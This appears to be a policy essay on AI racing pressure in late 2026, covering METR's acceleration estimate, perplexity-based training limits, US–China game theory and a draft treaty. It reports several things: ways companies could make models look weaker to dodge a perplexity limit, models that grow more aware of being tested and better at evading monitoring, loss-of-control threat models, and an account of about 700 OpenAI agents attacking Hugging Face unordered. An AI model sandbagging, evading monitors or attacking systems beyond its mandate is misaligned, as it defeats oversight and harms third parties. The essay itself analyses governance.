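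On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. It saw no shortage of data or computing power that would soon stop the acceleration.

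The estimate is rough. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 percent speedup to a tripling, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), and its staff disagreed among themselves. Progress may have been slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Anthropic may also have underrated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better.

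If METR is right about the cause, the acceleration came mainly from better methods, which AI helped to find. A limit on training compute would not have stopped companies from looking for such methods, though a strict enough limit could still have held the models back, because they needed compute for training. The two-firm example left out improvements in methods because it assumed that a unit of effort always yields the same progress.

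The factor of two also matters because a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress is one of the triggers for the promises to delay in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's estimate would put Anthropic close to or past that point. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the same report called a doubling plausible. From one of the leading indicators in that version, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

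Even a confirmed doubling would not oblige Anthropic to delay, because its promises also depend on clear evidence about its competitors. The company probably could not have had such evidence in the autumn of 2026.

A company whose researchers get twice as much done could also do twice as much testing, so faster progress does not by itself mean that safety work is being neglected. The best evidence of racing pressure would be how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and whether that division had changed. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess this. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing the company's own estimate of how much progress it had made on fundamental algorithms.

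METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable, and a careful company might do the same, but it means that rivalry between developers limited what the public could learn about the race. According to Kahn, AI safety experts severely criticized the restrictions, and many in that community now regard Anthropic as reckless.

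### New releases and models for internal use

The leading companies kept launching models after the September pledges. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October and, about two weeks later, a considerably stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which the public could not yet use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that the second announcement had largely invalidated the review he had just written of Argon's safety documents. Outsiders can hardly keep up with checking a company's safety claims if the product changes every two weeks. By late November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

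Both companies had stronger models from November that they had not released. Anthropic's scored well above Fable 5.2 in the company's own measurements. On November 20, news broke that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Keeping a model inside the company can be a safety measure, because outsiders can't misuse it. It also eases the rush to launch. But if the model helps build its successor, the company keeps racing without releasing anything, and rivals learn of its progress late or only by rumor. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests that restraint may not last if companies can hide their progress for long. A rule that applied only at release would therefore miss much of the competition of late 2026. A limit on training would cover it, provided inspectors could see unreleased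 models.

### Racing without a binding limit

The evidence does not firmly show that the pledges failed or that a binding limit would fail too. METR compared October 2026 with October 2025, and the pledges were only a few weeks old at the end of that period, so most of the acceleration must have happened before anyone promised to slow down. To see any effect of the pledges, METR would have to measure Anthropic's speed again later.

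Even if a later measurement found no slowdown, it would tell us little about a binding limit. A company that slowed down in the autumn of 2026 had no assurance that its rivals would follow. It still expected a large reward for having the best model, and it would have faced no penalty for continuing at full speed. The racing models predict a race under these conditions. A binding limit would change at least some of them, by giving each company evidence about its rivals and reducing what it could gain by moving first. The summer's pauses also do not show that a binding limit would succeed, because they were brief, they followed an alarming event, and the companies chose what to stop.

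The events of 2026 suggest that outside evaluation and disclosure can spread between AI companies on their own. Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic's outside evaluators, and in November OpenAI arranged for four groups to work inside the company. OpenAI also published sensitive figures about its models that month, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. Both steps gave rivals some useful information, but neither required a company to develop its models more slowly. The pauses did require this, but they lasted only weeks.

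### A waiting period and a delayed training run

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thought companies should go slowly enough to get through the current period safely. He proposed a five-part law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole.

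One of Amodei's proposals is that a company that trains a model that advances the frontier should wait a set number of days, which he put at 14, before using it for AI research. The wait is meant to interrupt the loop in which each new model is immediately used to develop the next, and to leave time for tests before the model gets access to the company's research.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the 14-day wait might slow a company down. Suppose its current model lets researchers work at twice their unaided speed, and a new model would raise that to 2.2 times. During the wait, they complete 28 days' worth of unaided work with the old model. They could have done the same work in 12.7 days with the new one, so the company loses little more than a day. If the new model would have let them work at three times their unaided speed, the company loses almost five days. The rule therefore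 delays a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when testers most need the time. For ordinary improvements, it would guarantee a period of testing but hardly slow progress.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about self-improvement, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. This was a more expensive step, and Anthropic took it without an agreement. But the delay has to be compared with METR's estimate. Even if it stopped all of the company's progress for six weeks, which a delay to one pretraining run would not do, a company moving at twice its old speed would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

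Amodei justifies such unilateral steps by what he calls a race to the top. When a good candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such cases, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is very real, and that his strategy has a tension, because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. The quick spread of outside evaluators fits his account. It is less clear that recruitment could persuade a rival to accept a six-week delay, which would be a much larger sacrifice than outside evaluation.

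### Pachocki's proposal for a perplexity limit

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to measure how far they had gone and agree where to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well a model does this.

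To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With *N* tokens and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*).

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss.

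Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, with natural logarithms), though he does not know what they will be. He also expects that, at that stage, current ways of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be more aware of being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a replacement for the current monitoring method, which is to have people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out.

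Ending the limit at a milestone instead of on a date could change what companies compete over. The naval treaties expired at the end of 1936, and Japan could prepare for that date by building ships. Only safety research would lift Pachocki's limit, so a company that wanted it to end would have to fund that research, and safety work would become a way of getting ahead. The danger is that every company would also have a reason to declare the milestone reached too early. Pachocki does not name a judge in the post, and the proposal would need one who gained nothing from ending the limit early.

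Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and hoped that the field would agree on common limits.

### Progress at a fixed perplexity

A limit based on perplexity alone would leave post-training free, a problem that Pachocki listed himself. In his reply for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan used OpenAI's own figures to show how large it is. Faisal gives the numbers, which combine OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index by Epoch AI:

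| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, gaining 22 points in 11 months with no real change in loss. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models usually gain 16.6 points a year, although Anthropic's version of the index may use a slightly different scale. Reasoning models were an unusually large step, and companies might not find another like it. But a perplexity limit at GPT-4o's level would not have slowed OpenAI during those 11 months.

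In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the usual effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each underlying model's perplexity, adjusted for differences in how the models divide text, and fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score from that perplexity and the release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the usual progress would have continued at a fixed perplexity, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent.

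Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his result applies to closed frontier models, which he thinks is far from certain. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into post-training than these developers did. It could also be larger, because some of the later open-weight models probably learned from stronger closed models by distillation, and a limit would slow the improvement of those closed models too. In the two-firm example, a cap that halved progress relieved only a fifth of the pressure when the prize stayed the same, so even the slowdown in Ivanov's main estimate might not relieve much of it.

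A limit would affect more of the industry's progress now than it would have a few years ago. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph is partly due to how the company measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

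The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports a limit on perplexity but considers it incomplete. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could build still smarter systems despite the limit. They still expect a real standard, even a partial one, to make it easier to add limits on post-training later. The history of cruisers gives some reason to doubt this, because by the time Britain and the United States tried to extend naval limits to them, each had building programs to defend.

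### Ways around a perplexity limit

A company might also keep to the limit by making its models look worse than they are. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, and a single zero makes its perplexity infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not notice a subtler one, such as choosing training data that worsens the score. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reported a similar objection from Kaplan, that a company could change its training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

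Honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in sixteen. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Testers can correct for this by adjusting for the length of the text, as Ivanov did. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for all the companies.

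A harder problem is that companies could keep finding better training methods during the limit and save them for later. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, models might improve in a rush and return close to the original trend. Other developers could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some kind of backlog, and that a backlog is harmful overall only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

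Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic already has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of model development AI now does and people's ability to monitor these systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

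Kaplan would track pretraining loss, but would also measure a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring general capability would capture gains from post-training. Measuring the effect on AI research would capture the source of acceleration that METR identified, which neither a compute cap nor a perplexity limit addresses directly. Embedded auditors would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use.

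From these measurements, the parties could learn how fast a company was progressing and how dangerous its models were becoming, but not whether it was neglecting safety work to keep up. To judge that, auditors would need to know how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety, which Anthropic did not allow METR to assess.

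## The United States, China and the terms of a mutual limit

Amodei thought that companies could slow down on their own only as far as their lead over China allowed, and governments face a similar constraint. If Washington and Beijing each expect the other to use a pause to get ahead, neither will want its companies to stop, whatever the companies have pledged. A limit on both countries could remove that fear, but only if each government trusted the other to keep to it and was willing to give up the chance of winning.

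### The American and Chinese positions

On September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters." Taken literally, his objection is to the United States pausing alone, and a limit that verifiably bound China would answer it.

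President Donald Trump's objection is harder to answer, because a government that wants to stay ahead may lose something even from a limit that its rival obeys. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

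Chinese official statements on the talks with Washington are brief. The state news agency Xinhua's account of the September meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, which says only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China's foreign ministry had set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The ministry supported risk testing and international rules, but insisted that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed unilateral measures that obstruct others.

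China's president, Xi Jinping, took a similar line in Shenzhen, urging the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Some Chinese officials may also distrust the idea of arms control with Washington. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls that when he told a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets took to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

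The September talks avoided the main disagreement, which is over export controls on AI chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American trade representative kept the controls out of the talks, although Beijing most wants to discuss them. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI. At the White House later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel, which does not restrict what either country may train.

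### Safety rules and the fear of falling behind

Both countries have relaxed AI rules while trying to compete. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," which made it official policy to sustain American dominance in the field. Rivalry was the stated reason, but probably not the only one, since his administration dislikes regulation in general.

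In April 2023, China's internet regulator proposed requiring companies that offer generative AI to the public to ensure that their training data were accurate. Three months later, it issued final rules that required only effective measures to improve the data and exempted systems not offered to the public. This made it easier for Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT. But fear of falling behind may not have caused the change, because no developer could have fully met the original requirement. The rules also dealt mostly with content, so they are weak evidence about tests for dangerous abilities.

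### Why each side must be able to check the other

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give an example of how a government that takes the danger seriously could still race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10 percent risk and build.

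An agreement changes that choice only if it lowers the 20 percent figure to below 10 percent. Signing alone might lower it only to 15 percent, but inspectors who could find a secret project in time might lower it to 5 percent.

Katzke and Futerman's game of racing and restraint leads to the same conclusion. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth. With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back, so Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

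The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone, and Bessent seems to value a lead more than that. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would keep to the limit before it did the same. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice however much the state trusted its rival, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

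Inspections would help even then, because a state that gets caught loses its advantage. Suppose inspectors discover a secret project in time with probability *q*, and both states race if they do. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − *q*) + *q*, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint if *q* is above about 18 percent. Without inspections, *q* depends on what spies and satellites can find, and if they find nothing, the pressure to race is the same as before.

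Inspections can be hard to accept, though. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose civilian and military uses look alike, as is true of most AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on scattered computers or with much less computation. Post-training a freely available model is already harder to detect than pretraining a frontier one.

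### What states would still compete over

Even under a well-inspected limit on frontier training, governments would still compete for chips, because a country with more of them could run more copies of its models during the limit and train faster when it ended. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said afterward that China was ordering few of the second-tier chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

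Military use would also continue. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this means that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement. An army could still use AI to choose targets, plan attacks or break into networks, and could try to do so faster than its rival.

With free models available, any government could post-train one for its own army or industry without doing any frontier training. Disputes over copying would probably continue. On the day Bessent ruled out a pause, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless.

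The largest contest might be over who uses AI most widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends more on how well it spreads a new technology through its economy than on whether it invented it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares past industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine-based manufacturing across American industry and to the many ordinary engineers who could make it work.

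Katzke and Futerman cite Ding's work with Allan Dafoe on electricity and AI. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier, because it can adopt what others have developed.

If Ding is right, governments would lose less from a limit on frontier training than they fear. A country that put today's models to work in its factories, schools and hospitals could gain more than one that trained a slightly better model. But most of the rivalry would continue, so the limit would ease the pressure to race less than its supporters hope. Officials in a hurry might press hospitals or power companies to adopt AI before anyone had tested it there. Any resulting failures could be serious, but they would usually be easier to notice and correct than the loss of control over a superintelligence.

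### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat itself

The history that Ding describes may be a poor guide if AI improves very suddenly. Some advocates of racing expect superintelligence to give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and also assume that governments are rational and well informed. They argue that a country that held these assumptions should be afraid to race.

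They argue that a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centers before the system was finished, using hackers or conventional weapons, and risk a wider war. Secrecy would not solve this problem. The leader would lose its advantage if spies could steal the system, and the rival would have more reason to attack if they could not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

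If the leader did finish, it might lose control of the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very rapid jump in ability would give one country such an advantage, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress. But a rapid jump would leave almost no time to develop ways to control the system.

A country that won the race and kept control of its AI system would still face danger at home. The few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country, which makes a coup more likely. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that some Americans want to race to protect.

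Together with Ding's argument, this leaves little reason to race to the frontier regardless of the risk. If progress is gradual, a country can catch up by adopting what others have made, and if progress is sudden enough to be decisive, racing endangers the winner too. But a lead can be valuable without being decisive. A country that could break into its rival's networks for six months before the rival learned to stop it would gain a lot and might run little risk of disaster. Governments may be thinking mainly of leads like this, and neither argument gives them a strong reason to stop racing.

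Katzke and Futerman's numbers also reflect a judgment about the danger that political leaders may not share. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. But this can happen only if leaders believe that the danger to themselves is real. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China got ahead shows that he thinks winning is important, but it does not mention the risk that comes with winning.

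### A draft agreement that limits nearly everything

The most thorough proposal for a mutual limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty could last for decades, until researchers had solved the main problems of alignment and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse.

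Each of its main provisions would close off a different way of continuing the race:

| Provision | Competition it would block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Larger new models | New general models would use less training compute than DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the agreement | Turning free or older models into much stronger ones | Existing products would improve little |
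| Approval for runs above 10²² FLOP | Untested new methods in medium-sized runs | Developers would show their code and data to foreign inspectors |
| Declaration and monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Secret training | Owners of small clusters might have to move them |
| Tracking of new AI chips from the factory onward | Stockpiling chips for a later race | Governments would supervise a whole industry |
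| Ban on research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips | Getting more from the permitted computation | Lost science and close monitoring of researchers |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits would be much stricter than a freeze at the current frontier. Scher and colleagues chose them partly because nobody can predict how large a model has to be to become dangerous, and partly to allow for improvements in methods.

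The separate limit on post-training is a response to models whose weights are publicly available. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using the published models, but think a treaty could stop people from making large changes to them.

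DeepSeek's R1 shows roughly what this limit would allow. Its post-training took 147,000 chip-hours on chips about as fast as H100s. If the chips ran at 20 to 40 percent of their full speed, that comes to about 1 to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft would probably have forbidden the work, but only narrowly.

The limit would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, which implies 10²³ in about ten weeks. A group with a free model and $500,000 worth of chips could therefore do nearly as much post-training as DeepSeek did for R1, without owning a cluster large enough to declare. This would break the rules, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, but inspectors might not notice. The draft could do more to stop large companies from moving the race to post-training than to stop small groups from doing post-training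 in secret.

The ban on research is the most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, but defend this one because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 80 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A limit on computation alone would therefore lose much of its effect in that time.

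To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so watching those few hundred might be feasible. A new idea that needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers would be harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

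Companies could continue to run existing models and sell access to them, so they would still compete on price, convenience and adoption, and through inference. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern," and METR later judged that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. An agreement signed now might therefore need stricter rules than the draft's.

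### Who would check, and who would enforce

The United States and China, which have good reason to distrust each other, would run the agreement. Each would have inspectors at large training runs and could refuse approval. Both would continue to spy on each other, and the draft forbids them to interfere with satellites and similar means of checking compliance.

Under the agreement's procedure for surprise inspections, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the executive council had approved the visit by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other side could respond with sanctions. Still, the procedure would depend on the suspect's consent in the case where inspections matter most, when one of the two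 strongest countries may be cheating.

If sanctions failed, the draft would allow countries to sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its data centers, which Scher and colleagues treat as a last resort. *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful, arguing that rational governments would seldom need such threats because they would understand that racing was against their interests. Military enforcement might deter cheating, but a mistake about what a data center was doing could start the kind of war the agreement should help prevent.

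The agreement would also have to cover countries other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose denying AI chips to countries that refuse to join, while letting members continue to buy and use them. France and Italy faced no comparable penalty for staying outside the naval limits of 1930.

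This design would ease racing pressure on companies more than a cap on pretraining would, because it would rule out most of the ways they could get ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up useful advances, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government currently has the political will to sign such an agreement.

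### A threat to bring China to the table

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, meaning measures that would hold back China's progress, to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down.

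An example with invented numbers shows why the terms matter so much to the country that is behind. Suppose the best American model scores 150 on some measure of ability, the best Chinese model scores 144, and both improve by 12 points a year, so China is six months behind. If both countries stop today, China stays 6 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both halve their speed, the gap is still 6 points, but China now needs a year to reach the present American level.

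With a ceiling at 156, by contrast, the United States would reach the limit in six months and China in a year, and after that they would be level. China therefore has an obvious reason to prefer the ceiling, and an American government that wants to preserve its lead has an obvious reason to reject it. A country may support one limit and oppose another, even if both would slow progress at the frontier.

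The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has a similar problem. It would give China an equal veto, but it would also let American companies keep using the stronger models they had already trained. Chinese companies could not train models of the same size, and China might see this as permanent second place in practice. Japan's resentment of its smaller naval ratio shows that such an arrangement can cause trouble even after a government has agreed to it.

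China would have more reason to accept an agreement that let it reach a common ceiling if it believed that refusing would mean losing access to chips and falling further behind. Restricting chips is the most obvious threat, but the United States may have weakened it by keeping export controls out of the September talks and then tightening them in November without asking for a limit in return. The threat will also weaken as China builds its own chips, although Bessent thinks China is many years behind.

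The threat could also hinder the agreement it is meant to produce. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees the American "zero sum" attitude as the main obstacle. If Beijing believed Washington would restrict chips regardless of what China did, it would have no reason to make concessions. The United States would have to specify which restrictions it would lift, and lift them once inspectors confirmed China was complying.

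### Cooperating without slowing down

Some forms of cooperation, such as the alert channel, do not require either country to slow down. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If a similar group attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A quick message over the channel could prevent a dangerous response.

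Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a channel does not require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. There is some precedent. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, even though the two countries were competing intensely over AI.

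A channel helps only if the other side answers, and in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The new system also relies on each government to report its own incidents, and an embarrassed government may stay silent. It does not include the companies, which would probably know about an incident first.

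Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could relieve a little of the pressure on companies, because a test that someone else has designed takes less time and money to run. But it would not reduce the reward for coming first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" when it comes to reducing competition.

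These measures could still prepare the way for a limit. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. If the two governments answered each other's alerts honestly for a year or two, each would have some evidence of how the other behaves when the truth is embarrassing. They could then declare their largest data centers, which would reveal few new secrets because intelligence agencies can probably find them anyway. The declarations would also give inspectors a place to start.
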